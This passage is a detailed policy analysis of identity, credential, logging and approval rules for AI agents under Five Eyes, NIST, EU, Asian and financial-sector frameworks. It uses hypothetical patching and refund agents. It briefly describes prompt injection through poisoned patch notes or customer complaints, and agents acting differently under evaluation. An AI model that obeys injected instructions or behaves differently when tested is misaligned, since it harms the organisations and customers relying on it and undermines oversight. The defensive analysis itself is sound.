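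Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, shows how well this can work. Even its lowest maturity level requires organisations to block privileged accounts from the internet, email and web services, unless those accounts are explicitly authorised to use online services. The directorate wrote that rule for human administrators, who might open a malicious attachment while logged in with full rights. It suits the maintenance agent even better, because an agent that reads suppliers' patch notes on the web is exposed to prompt injection while it holds administrator rights. To comply, the company could have one agent read the notes and another, with no internet access, install the patches. The installing agent would still have to treat the first agent's summary as untrusted.

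Other parts of the framework suit agents less well. At higher maturity levels, the Essential Eight requires organisations to disable privileged access after 12 months unless someone revalidates it. That interval is reasonable for an employee whose job changes slowly, but an agent might receive several new models and dozens of new tools in a year, any of which could change how it uses its access.

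The joint guidance acknowledges that the relevant standards are immature and that security tools for agents have gaps. It also recommends research methods that most IT departments have never used, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work correctly. The advice to use existing frameworks is therefore best understood as advice about where to start and who should be in charge.

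### "Only" low-risk tasks

In their introduction, the agencies advise that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They later recommend just-in-time credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions" and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Organisations that followed the introduction literally would seem to have few such calls to protect.

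One way to reconcile the two is to separate risk from privilege. Privilege describes an agent's rights, while risk depends on what happens if it misuses them. An agent with full administrator rights on a test machine that the company wipes every night is privileged, but its task is low-risk. Controls for privileged calls would still make sense for this agent, because stolen test credentials may help an intruder move elsewhere. However, this distinction doesn't explain why the agencies also set approval rules for "high stakes actions" and for deleting critical records, which are not low-risk.

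The document's conclusion suggests a better explanation. It tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases. They say agents approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work "autonomously", which implies that people may decide to move them. On this reading, "only" describes the present stage, and the detailed controls are for organisations that go further.

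There are still good arguments for the strict reading. Prompt injection has no reliable fix, and permissions limit only what an agent can reach. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, and advised that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other safeguards, it may be a poor use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably with existing methods. They say agents may behave differently under evaluation, and test results can change with minor differences in wording.

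The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a company might instead drop a low-value process or use a simpler solution. A conventional patching tool would then do much of the maintenance agent's work, leaving the agent to read the notes and propose an order of work. That division seems sound because the conventional tool, rather than the unpredictable agent, would hold the administrator rights.

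One argument against the strict reading is that refusing to use an agent also carries risks. Servers may stay unpatched longer if a human administrator has to patch them. If a company bans agents, employees may still run them under their own accounts, without a registry entry or a separate log.

Organisations have already moved past low-risk tasks. The joint guidance opens by describing agents as increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. NIST reports that businesses and their customers are deploying agents rapidly, and that people commonly give agents their own credentials. Neither source gives figures, so the share of agents with privileged access is unknown. But the agencies still had to advise organisations that had not followed their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, such as a power company that needs to secure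 an agent already in its control room.

### When to give an agent more autonomy

The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back, but they set no thresholds and don't define "low-risk", so operators following the staged approach have no test for moving to the next stage.

The maintenance company might at first let the agent only inspect servers and propose patches. The agent could then install patches on test machines, later on web servers with Priya approving each restart, and finally on databases. Before allowing restarts without individual approval, the company would want to be fairly sure that the agent damages a server in fewer than one restart in a hundred.

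If the true failure rate is p and restarts are independent, the chance of n restarts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so after 299 consecutive successes the company could rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. At four restarts an evening, that takes 75 evenings. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, it would need 2,995 successes, or three years at 250 evenings a year.

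The calculation overstates the agent's reliability because it assumes that conditions stay the same. A new model or tool makes the earlier record much less relevant, and few models stay in service unchanged for three years. The calculation also leaves out attackers, who choose the conditions under which the agent fails. A clean record with patch notes from honest suppliers doesn't show how the agent would handle poisoned ones. Before giving the agent more rights, the company should attack it in a test environment, as the agencies also recommend, and ask whether the company could recover from the worst thing the new rights allow. It could recover web-03 within minutes, but no number of successful evenings would justify extending the agent's rights to a database without a recent backup.

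### NIST's concept paper

NIST assumes that businesses will give agents real authority, and is looking for standard ways to manage it. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. The draft lists questions and candidate technologies but sets no requirements.

The proposed project would demonstrate how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track where their prompts and data came from. Booth and colleagues suggest three settings for the project.

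- Agents for office work, such as managing calendars or drafting policy documents
- Agents that analyse security data and recommend or take action
- Agents that help to develop and deploy software

Only the first of these seems to be the low-risk work that the joint guidance permits. According to the concept paper, security agents carry an elevated risk because of the data they handle. An agent in a deployment pipeline may be able to change the software that every customer uses.

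Besides the certificate and token standards already described, two other candidates are the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) and Next Generation Access Control. SCIM lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others. If the maintenance agent has accounts in six systems, removing it from the registry could trigger its removal from all six, whereas an administrator deleting the accounts by hand might forget one. SCIM doesn't authenticate anyone or decide what they may do. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as one connected graph, and events can change the policy. For example, the start of a database backup could automatically withdraw the right to restart that database.

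In the paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation would set the sensitivity of an answer that an agent compiles from several sources, and how it would check the user's right to that answer. Permission checks on individual files miss the problem, because harmless sources may become sensitive when combined. For example, an employee may be allowed to read the staff directory, the travel calendar and the building access schedule. An agent that joins them can report which executives' offices will be empty next week, even though nobody decided whether the employee should have that information.

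The project covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside parties for now, though later phases may cover them. This choice makes a working demonstration more likely but postpones the case where existing standards are weakest. An agent like the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal would be out of scope for the portal's operator.

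### More than 600 responses and a planned project

Spruce Systems, in one of more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, proposed attaching an agent's identity and capabilities to the environment in which it runs, much as companies already provision isolated containers for ordinary software. An operator could then set up identity and permissions together, but two agents in the same environment would presumably share an identity.

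NIST drew on the responses for its August blog post, which is much more definite than the concept paper. In the post, NIST calls for short-lived credentials, having asked in the paper how long an agent's identity should last. It also accepts that employees will keep running agents on their own machines. For those agents, it recommends a hardened "harness", the software that surrounds the model and limits what it can do, or a sandbox where the agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

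The project has moved slowly. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, has posted a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. Its page still describes the project as potential, and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, was due to speak in November about a "planned" project. If it goes ahead, engineers will build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide explaining how they did it. Companies tend to find such guides useful because they contain actual configurations, but a guide based on particular products can become outdated quickly.

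### Control overlays for agents

NIST's planned overlays could have more legal effect. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline to a particular use. An overlay selects controls from the existing catalogue, SP 800-53, and fills in the details the catalogue leaves open.

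Control AU-3, for instance, requires a record of who was involved in an event. A hypothetical overlay for agents might specify that "who" includes the agent, the running copy and the person it was acting for. AC-6 requires least privilege, and the same overlay might add that an agent's restart rights expire after ten minutes. Today, two federal departments can both comply with the catalogue while logging very different things about their agents. If both adopted the same overlay, their logs would be comparable.

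NIST invited comments on the idea of control overlays in August 2025 and released an annotated outline in January 2026 for predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast rather than act. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The trade publication ExecutiveGov gives an office assistant that creates calendar entries as an example of the agents these overlays would cover. Controls designed for such an assistant would need considerable strengthening to suit an agent with administrator rights.

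The status of the main US documents is as follows.

| Document | Status | Written for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 control catalogue | Final | No, but it covers processes acting for users |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final, September 2026 | No |
| Concept paper on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 | Yes |
| Practice guide on agent identity | Planned | Yes |
| Overlays for single and multiple agents | Proposed | Yes |
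| Key Practices for incidents | Published, October 2026, voluntary | Yes, mainly in training and testing |

The final documents on access control are not specific to agents, and most of the agent-specific ones are unfinished. A company that needs a standard now for buying or auditing an agent can apply SP 800-53 and the token guidelines, and use the joint guidance to interpret them for agents.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a final report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists future work on updating NIST's incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

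### The five countries' own measures

The five countries share one document but have different domestic rules and priorities. In the United States, work since May has focused on logging and on incidents in AI companies' test environments. Australia's government has turned towards regulation since the Medicare breach. It plans to create a dedicated regulator and is considering mandatory incident reporting. The regulator would be able to impose penalties, which goes well beyond the cyber agencies' advisory role.

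In January 2025, before the joint guidance appeared, the UK published a general *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. It sets 13 principles, and the European standards body ETSI has since used it as the basis for a standard. The code is voluntary, although it uses the word "shall". One provision says that where an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators shall grant it only the permissions its function requires, and shall assess the risk of those permissions. This in effect applies least privilege to agents. The provision is far less specific than the joint guidance the UK later signed, and doesn't tell an operator how to issue a credential or how long it should last.

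The joint guidance's reading list includes a primer from Canada's cyber centre on ten AI security actions. The list has a section for every authoring agency except New Zealand's. Signing a shared document lets a small agency efficiently give local organisations detailed advice, and New Zealand companies that sell to Australia or the US benefit from one set of recommendations.

### Germany, France and the European Union

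In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, jointly published design principles for systems based on language models. The principles apply zero trust, which means trusting no user, device or component merely because it is inside the network. The six principles include authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing and monitoring. The agencies treat the model as another component that the rest of the system shouldn't trust, so their advice is much the same as that in the joint guidance issued nine months later.

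The EU also has binding rules that affect agents, though they weren't written for them. A 2024 implementing regulation under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, applies to cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers and several other kinds of digital business. They must set up unique identities for their systems and users, log privileged access (including what administrative accounts do), and protect those logs from unauthorised changes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published advisory technical guidance in June 2025 on how to comply.

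These rules fit agents imperfectly. Under the regulation, companies must link each user's identity to a single person, and may allow identities shared by several people only where necessary, with explicit approval and documentation. If the maintenance company were a managed service provider in the EU, it would be unclear whether its agent was a user, which must be linked to one person, or part of a system, which needs only a unique identity. The second seems more natural, since the agent works for several administrators. In either case, running five agents under one administrator account would be hard to defend.

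### Singapore, Japan and China

In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency began consulting on a draft addendum about securing agentic AI, which supplements its voluntary guidelines on AI security. The draft advises organisations to map an agent's workflow step by step and place controls where the risks arise. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and access before deployment and defining checkpoints that require human approval.

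The Singaporean approach differs in emphasis from the "only low-risk" advice. Singapore assumes that organisations will use agents for worthwhile tasks, some of them risky, and asks them to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The practical result may be similar, because an organisation that maps the maintenance agent's workflow honestly would find that restarting databases is its most dangerous step and would probably require approval for it.

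Japan relies on broad principles. Its ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business* are voluntary. Under the AI law it passed in 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law contains no penalties. Japan, Singapore, Germany and France all endorsed the secure AI development guidelines that the UK and US led in 2023, so their approaches share a starting point with the 2026 joint guidance, although none of the four signed it.

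China's relevant rules are older and compulsory. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Under the accompanying protection scheme, operators grade their systems by importance. At level three of five, the technical standard calls for a unique identity for every user who logs in, regular credential changes, and audit records containing the time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Operators must also have approval procedures for system changes and important operations. These procedures would probably cover an agent restarting a production server.

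### Where the approaches differ

The table compares the advice written for agents with three sets of binding rules written for systems in general.

| | Separate agent identity | Short-lived credentials | Logging | Human approval | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US) | Yes, with its own keys or certificates | Yes, expiring when the job ends | Tool use, exchanges between agents, changes of privilege | Before high-impact actions | Voluntary |
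| NIST's work on agent identity (US) | Yes, bound to the user or system that operates the agent | Yes, matched to the agent's lifetime | Actions linked to the agent's identity | Useful, but easily overused | Draft and voluntary |
| SP 800-53 (US) | Unique identity for users, associated with processes acting for them | Replaced at intervals the organisation sets | Six basic items, with optional additions | Two-person approval available as an option | Binding on federal departments |
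| NIS2 implementing regulation (EU) | Unique identity for systems and users | Changed at set intervals | Privileged access and administrators' activities | General control of system changes | Binding on listed digital businesses |
| Protection scheme, level three (China) | Unique identity for users who log in | Changed regularly | Time, user, event type and result | For system changes and important operations | Binding on network operators |

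The binding rules and the advice for agents differ most on credentials. The binding rules date from a time when most credentials were passwords and changing them every few months was good practice. A company could satisfy all three sets of these rules with a key that lasts 90 days. The advice for agents assumes that software can replace a certificate every half hour.

The agencies also disagree about how much to rely on human approval. The joint guidance treats it as an essential safeguard and lists situations that call for it, whereas NIST puts more emphasis on consent fatigue and on designing agents that need to ask less often. The maintenance company could reasonably follow the joint guidance for database restarts, where the stakes justify interrupting Priya, and NIST for everything else.

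An instruction to use mutual TLS or just-in-time credentials is easy to audit, and a supplier can't satisfy it with a vague assurance. But it can also encourage organisations to tick off technologies without asking what each one proves, as with the claim that mutual TLS provides non-repudiation. Principles such as those in the UK code and the Franco-German document stay relevant for longer because they don't depend on a particular protocol, but two companies can both claim to follow them and run agents with very different rights.

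Restricting agents and managing them are compatible, because an operator needs working controls to enforce a restriction. A company that limits its agent to test servers must still give it an identity that production servers will reject. If the agent uses an employee's account instead, it can access everything that employee can, even if company policy allows it to do only low-risk tasks.

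## Financial rules on system accounts and audit records

Most of the advice written for agents is voluntary, but a bank that gives an agent access to customers' accounts must already follow binding rules. Card companies, legislators and regulators wrote these rules for people and conventional software, but the rules apply whatever technology the bank chooses. The main ones are the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies (23 NYCRR Part 500, or "Part 500"), and Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

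Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has a licensed branch in New York and owns an American brokerage. The bank runs an AI agent that handles complaints about charges. A customer writes that a shop charged them €45 twice. The agent reads the customer's record and recent card payments, decides whether the complaint is justified, and can refund up to €200 without human approval. The bank's registry lists Lena, who manages the refunds team, as the agent's owner.

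### Which rules reach the refund agent

| Rules | Who must comply | When they cover the refund agent | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Anyone who stores, processes or transmits payment card data | When it can reach card numbers | Card companies, through contracts |
| DORA | Banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU | Whenever the Frankfurt bank uses it | National supervisors, and the European Central Bank for the largest banks |
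| Part 500 | Companies licensed under New York's banking, insurance or financial services law | When the New York branch uses it | New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) |
| Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | When it creates or handles the brokerage's records | The SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator |

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, writes PCI DSS but does not enforce it. According to TrustAtlas' *PCI DSS*, a company's transaction volume determines whether it can assess itself or needs an on-site assessment. The bank can reduce how much of the standard applies to the agent by giving it a token in place of the card number, since a refund needs only a reference to the original payment. The agent may still be in scope if it connects to systems that hold the real numbers.

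DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* sets out its detailed duties on access and logging and lets firms adapt them to their size and risks.

Whether Part 500 applies depends on who issued the bank's licence. It covers the Frankfurt bank's New York branch, but generally not a federally chartered bank, even one based in Manhattan.

Rule 17a-4 covers the least of the agent's work. It applies to the brokerage but not the bank, so it does not cover the €45 card refund. If the agent refunded a trading commission to a brokerage customer, the brokerage would have to keep the records of that refund.

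### Accounts that no person uses

PCI DSS has the most detailed requirements for software accounts. Requirement 7.2.5, reproduced in WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges*, limits each account to the least privilege the application needs to operate. The requirement has been mandatory since 31 March 2025 and applies unchanged to the refund agent. The agent may look up the disputed payment and issue a refund, but the bank has no reason to let it export the card database.

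A related requirement, set out in WithPCI's *8.6.2 Passwords/passphrases for any application and system accounts*, bars companies from writing the passwords of certain system accounts into scripts or configuration files. NIST also criticises this practice. The ban covers only accounts that permit interactive login, where a person enters credentials to work directly through the account.

Requirement 8.6.1, the rule on interactive login, fits agents badly. As reproduced by the compliance service SECURITM, it requires the company to prevent interactive use of system accounts except in exceptional circumstances, limit how long it lasts and have management approve it. The company must also be able to attribute every action to an individual user. The rule assumes that a system account runs fixed code until a person takes it over. The refund agent chooses its actions case by case, much as a person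 at a keyboard would, without anyone logging in.

If an assessor treated the agent's work as interactive, the bank would breach 8.6.1 every day, because handling complaints is not an exceptional circumstance. The more natural reading is that 8.6.1 does not apply, since the agent is not a person. On that reading, the duty to attribute every action to an individual would not apply either, and the bank could comply with a log that names no human.

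It is also unclear how the requirement for unique identity applies to agents. ManageEngine's *PCI DSS Requirement 8* describes the core rule as a unique ID for every user who needs access. Tenable's *Control Objective 4* describes the underlying principle more broadly, as establishing the identity of "an individual or process". Sharing one account between two agents would be hard to defend under that principle, but the rule about users does not clearly forbid it.

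The EU text is better on this point. Article 20 of the Commission's regulation requires unique identification and authentication of "natural persons and systems", which includes an agent. The next paragraph, however, requires a unique account only for each member of staff at the bank and its technology suppliers. The bank must therefore be able to identify both Lena and the refund agent, but the regulation requires a unique account only for Lena. The duty to manage accounts from creation to termination covers all accounts, so the bank must also close any account the agent has in an orderly way.

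Under Article 21, users must also be identifiable for their actions at all times, and firms should limit shared accounts as far as possible. A recital, which explains the regulation's purpose, allows shared accounts in exceptional cases if the firm can still establish who is accountable.

New York's wording is the most awkward to apply to agents. Justia's *Section 500.7* requires a company to limit access to what is "necessary to perform the user's job" and to end it promptly after the user leaves. An agent has tasks rather than a job, and it doesn't leave the company. Its owner may leave, but the section doesn't cover what should then happen to the agent's access.

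As adopted in 2017, the regulation defines an authorised user as any "employee, contractor, agent or other Person" with access (Arnold & Porter, *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500*, 2017). Because a "Person" is an individual or an organisation, "agent" here has its legal sense, as in an insurance agent, and doesn't include software. The 2023 amendments partly fill this gap by including service accounts in the definition of a privileged account. But that definition covers security functions, such as changing other accounts, so an AI agent that only pays refunds may still fall outside it.

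### Multi-factor login

Since 1 November 2025, Part 500 has required multi-factor authentication whenever a user accesses any of a company's information systems, as Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026) explains. A user must present two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have and something they are. The rule applies to individuals, so the refund agent can probably log in with a certificate alone.

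This favours giving the agent its own identity. If the agent uses Lena's account instead, the bank has to show how a login that requires Lena's phone happens 500 times a day without her. The bank would have to either weaken the login, which the regulator is trying to prevent, or ask the chief information security officer to approve another control in its place.

If NYDFS extended its multi-factor authentication rule to software, an agent would have difficulty meeting it. In its FAQ, the department does not accept certificates stored in software as something the user has, because an intruder can copy them. A private key that cannot leave a security chip would count. The agent would still need a factor from another category, and a password stored on the same machine would add very little security.

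### Dividing duties and approving changes

Banks have long divided the work of making payments among several people, so that nobody can both invent a claim and pay it. DORA's rules apply the same principle to access rights, requiring banks to prevent combinations that someone could use to get around controls. The refund agent reads the complaint, judges it and pays the refund by itself. That may be acceptable for €45. But if the agent could also change the account that receives refunds, one poisoned message could make it redirect the money and approve the payment. The bank should give the right to change that account to a different agent or, better, to a person.

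The same regulation requires those who approve a software change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. A new model or new instructions for the refund agent are best treated as such a change, since either can alter how the agent decides complaints. The bank must then test the change, document its purpose and have a way to reverse it. Many banks will use a model that runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier may update it without notice. The bank can't approve a change it doesn't know about, so it needs a contract that fixes the model version or requires advance notice of updates.

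A financial firm also remains responsible when it rents the whole agent from a supplier. In its *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third Party Service Providers* (2025), NYDFS reminds companies that they may not delegate responsibility for compliance to a supplier. DORA likewise makes a financial firm fully responsible for what it outsources.

### What goes into the log

Requirement 10 of PCI DSS contains the only fixed list of log fields in these rules. The bank must log seven types of event, including access to card data, failed attempts at access, changes to credentials, and any stopping or pausing of the log. Its log of administrators' actions must cover interactive use of system accounts too, as the assessment firm Schellman points out. Each entry must show who acted, the type of event, the time, the outcome, where the event originated, and which data or system it affected. For the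 refund, one line is enough:

`2026-12-03 14:20:11 refund-agent refunds EUR 45 on payment 88213 from app-12: success`

These fields are close to those in NIST's AU-3 and have the same gaps. The line records that the agent paid €45, but not which message led it to pay.

DORA's rules list the areas a bank must log, but not the fields each record must contain. The bank must log events related to access control and identity, capacity, changes, system operations, and network traffic, and it chooses which events to log and in how much detail. Part 500 requires systems that can reconstruct material financial transactions, and audit trails designed to detect and respond to attacks that could materially harm the company, but it lists neither areas nor fields.

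"Material" is hard to apply to an agent that makes many small payments. No regulator would call a single €45 refund material to a bank. But if an attacker found wording that made the agent approve false complaints and used it 10,000 times, the bank would lose €450,000 and would need the record of each refund to work out what had happened.

The next table takes the facts that an investigator would want about the refund and compares them with the four sets of rules.

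| Fact about the refund | Does any of the rules expressly require a record? |
|---|---|
| Time, outcome and payment affected | Yes, PCI DSS |
| Account that acted | Yes, PCI DSS, and DORA requires users to be identifiable |
| Customer's original message | Only at the brokerage, under Rule 17a-4 |
| Running copy of the agent | No |
| Model and instructions in use | No, though DORA requires documentation when they change |
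| Other agents involved, and for whom they acted | No |
| Facts and policy version behind the permission | No |
| Model's written reasoning | No |

A supervisor could still argue that some of these facts are compulsory. Part 500 defines a cybersecurity event to include any attempt to misuse an information system, and a customer who hides instructions in a complaint is attempting such misuse. A bank cannot detect that attack from an audit trail that omits the complaint's text, so the trail arguably isn't "designed to detect" it. DORA's rules similarly require enough detail to detect unusual activity. This seems a fair reading of both texts, but a bank cannot know in advance how much detail would satisfy a supervisor after an incident.

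Rule 17a-4 is the oldest of these rules, and it preserves the most useful evidence for a brokerage, although it was not designed for AI agents. A brokerage must keep the communications it receives and sends about its business, including internal ones. If a complaint contains malicious instructions that mislead the brokerage's agent, the brokerage must therefore keep the text of those instructions. The rule does not clearly cover instructions that the agent picked up from a web page, and it is unclear whether messages between two agents count as internal communications, as messages between two employees do.

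Recording the full text can conflict with PCI DSS, which prohibits most companies from keeping a card's security code after the payment has gone through, even in encrypted form, and requires them to make stored card numbers unreadable. Customers sometimes type both into a complaint, so a bank that logs the agent's entire input to produce better evidence under one part of the standard may violate another. Software should remove these numbers before the message reaches the model or the log.

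### How long the records last

PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately. DORA's rules set no period, so the bank must choose one based on its security objectives, its reasons for logging the event and its risk assessment. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep most records for three or six years, depending on their type, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two.

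Part 500 requires companies to keep records needed to reconstruct transactions for five years and security audit trails for three. National Law Review notes that an earlier draft set five years for everything. At least one reproduction of the adopted regulation, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.6* (2017), still has the draft's wording. A company that keeps both kinds of records for five years meets the retention requirement in either version.

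Suppose an attacker begins collecting false refunds in December 2026 and the bank notices 18 months later, in June 2028. If the bank kept its PCI DSS logs only for the minimum period, it no longer has those from the first six months of the fraud. If the refunds count as material, the New York branch must still have its transaction records and audit trails, so it can list what it paid, to whom and when. But it may not be able to establish how the attacker persuaded the agent, because no rule expressly required it to keep the complaints.

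Part 500 also requires companies to dispose of personal information they no longer need, unless another law requires them to keep it. DORA's rules limit the retention of incident evidence to what is necessary for its purpose.

The rules also differ in how they protect records. PCI DSS requires organisations to copy records promptly to a central server or to media that are hard to alter, and to use software that detects changes. DORA's rules require protection against tampering and deletion, synchronised clocks, and measures to detect logging failures.

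Since 2023, Rule 17a-4 has let brokers store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete history of changes and deletions from which they can recreate the original. The history must identify the individual who made each change, "if applicable". That qualifier allows for records that software creates or alters, but the rule does not expressly require a broker to name an agent that edits its records.

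### How often someone checks the agent's access

PCI DSS requires companies to review people's access on a stricter schedule than software's. They must review users' access at least every six months. For software accounts, requirement 7.2.5.1, in WithPCI's copy of the standard, requires only periodic reviews, at intervals the company sets in its own risk analysis. Management must also acknowledge that the access remains appropriate. If the bank classes the refund agent as a system account, the bank can set the review interval this way, although the agent has more discretion than some of the employees it replaced.

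DORA's rules require firms to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. New York requires an annual review of all user access. The largest companies it regulates, known as class A companies, must also monitor privileged activity and use a dedicated system for managing privileged access.

These intervals suit employees, whose mistakes accumulate slowly. Suppose an administrator accidentally raises the refund agent's limit from €200 to €2,000 the day after a review. At 500 refunds a day, the agent will have issued about 91,000 refunds under the wrong limit before a six-monthly review finds the error, and about 182,500 before an annual one.

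The per-request checks in the joint guidance would not necessarily catch a wrong refund limit in the agent's role. If the policy decision point compares each refund with that limit, it will apply the wrong limit every time. A bank needs periodic reviews to find mistakes in the permission itself, as well as per-request checks, which are better at catching misuse within the permission. It should also review the agent's rights whenever somebody changes its role, tools or model.

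### What the rule-makers have said about agents

The PCI Security Standards Council has been the most specific. The only "must" in its *AI Principles* is that companies deploy AI systems in compliance with whichever of the council's standards apply, and complexity does not excuse noncompliance. The rest of the document is guidance on what should, should not and may be done.

The principles treat identity much as the joint guidance does. Each AI system should have its own limited credentials, which the company can track and revoke. Where possible, these should be tied to the system so that a thief cannot reuse them. Logs should make actions traceable to the AI system and, where possible, allow audits of the prompts and reasoning behind an output. One person should be responsible for the AI system's actions, even if a large team runs it. For the refund agent, that person would be Lena or someone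 more senior.

The Council also holds that AI systems shouldn't perform roles that require formally accepting responsibility, such as giving management-level approval. An agent could therefore prepare the periodic review of system accounts, but a manager would have to sign it. The Council accepts that a person may approve patching through anything from blanket permission to a decision on each machine, depending on the risk. The same flexibility would presumably allow small refunds without individual approval.

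The principles permit AI systems to summarise logs but warn that summaries may keep reporting no problem when there is one. They also suggest planning for incidents as if an agent could be a malicious insider, which is sensible because it holds valid credentials and can follow a stranger's instructions.

These principles have not changed PCI DSS itself. Revilla, the founder of a payments software project, complains in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that version 4.0.1, from June 2024, has "nothing to say" about agents. This overstates the gap, since the requirements for system accounts and logs apply to agents without naming them. However, those requirements do not cover delegation, prompts or models. The PCI Security Standards Council was still working from version 4.0.1 in July 2026, when it published a comparison with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (listed on its *The AI Exchange* page).

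The PCI Security Standards Council's earlier *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) covers assessors' use of AI in their own work. It changes no security requirement and does not allow an AI system to replace the human assessor, so the bank can't have one agent certify another.

NYDFS has written about AI several times, mostly as an external threat. Its October 2024 letter explained how companies should use Part 500 to address risks such as AI-assisted fraud, and imposed no new duties, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024). Two more letters in May 2026 addressed models that can find and exploit software flaws quickly. These are not new rules either, but Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) interprets them as instructing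 companies to reconsider whether their existing programmes are adequate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) notes that the recommended steps may go beyond the regulation's minimum controls.

The department has only recently begun to look at customer-facing agents, such as the refund agent. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reported on 7 December that the department was asking about the current state of consumer-facing agents in financial services. The department is still collecting basic facts, so it is probably some way from writing rules about delegation tokens.

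### Whether finance is stricter

People often assume that financial rules must be stricter than general security advice. The comparison with the joint guidance is more mixed.

| | Joint guidance | PCI DSS | DORA rules | Part 500 | Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Every agent, with its own keys or certificates | Every user; less clear for software | People and systems | Not stated for software | Not covered |
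| Credential lifetime | Short, ending with the job | System passwords changed at intervals the firm sets | No fixed lifetime | Password policy that meets industry standards | Not covered |
| Log content | Prompts, tool use, reasoning, exchanges between agents, changes of privilege | Seven types of event, six fields | Five areas, with detail set by the firm | Enough to reconstruct material transactions and detect attacks | Business records and communications |
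| Log protection | No write access for agents; a human approves deletions | Central copies and detection of changes | Protection against tampering, and detection of logging failures | Secure maintenance | Unalterable storage or a full history of changes |
| Retention | No fixed period | 12 months | Set by the firm | Five years for transactions, three for audit trails | Three or six years for most records |
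| Penalty | None | Contractual penalties or loss of card business | Set by national law | Fines | Fines or suspension |

Financial regulators are stricter about enforcement. In 2023, NYDFS fined the lender OneMain $4.25 million, partly because administrators had shared accounts, which made it harder to identify an intruder. Section 500.7 does not expressly ban shared accounts, so the case shows that a regulator can infer a specific duty from a general one. A bank that runs five agents under one account should not assume this is allowed just because the section doesn't prohibit it expressly.

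In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms whose staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms did not keep. If the SEC treated messages between AI agents as business communications, a brokerage whose agents used an unlogged channel could face a similar case.

New York also requires a company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign a compliance filing by 15 April each year, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance*. Having to sign gives them a reason to ask how many agents the company runs, which the joint guidance can only recommend.

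Rule 17a-4 is arguably the strictest of all on log protection. The joint guidance concentrates on keeping agents away from their logs. Unalterable storage also stops the brokerage's own administrators from changing records, and they may have more reason than an agent to remove an embarrassing entry.

The joint guidance is stricter about controls at the time an agent acts. Suppose a customer disputes a €45 payment but hides an instruction in the complaint, and the agent refunds €180. The agent used its own account and stayed within its limit, and the log entry is accurate. The bank may have met every express access and logging requirement in the four sets of rules. Only checking the refund against the disputed payment would have stopped it, and none of the rules requires that check. The closest provisions are in DORA's rules, which grant privileged access on a need-to-use or ad hoc basis,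 and Part 500, which limits privileged accounts to the functions that require them.

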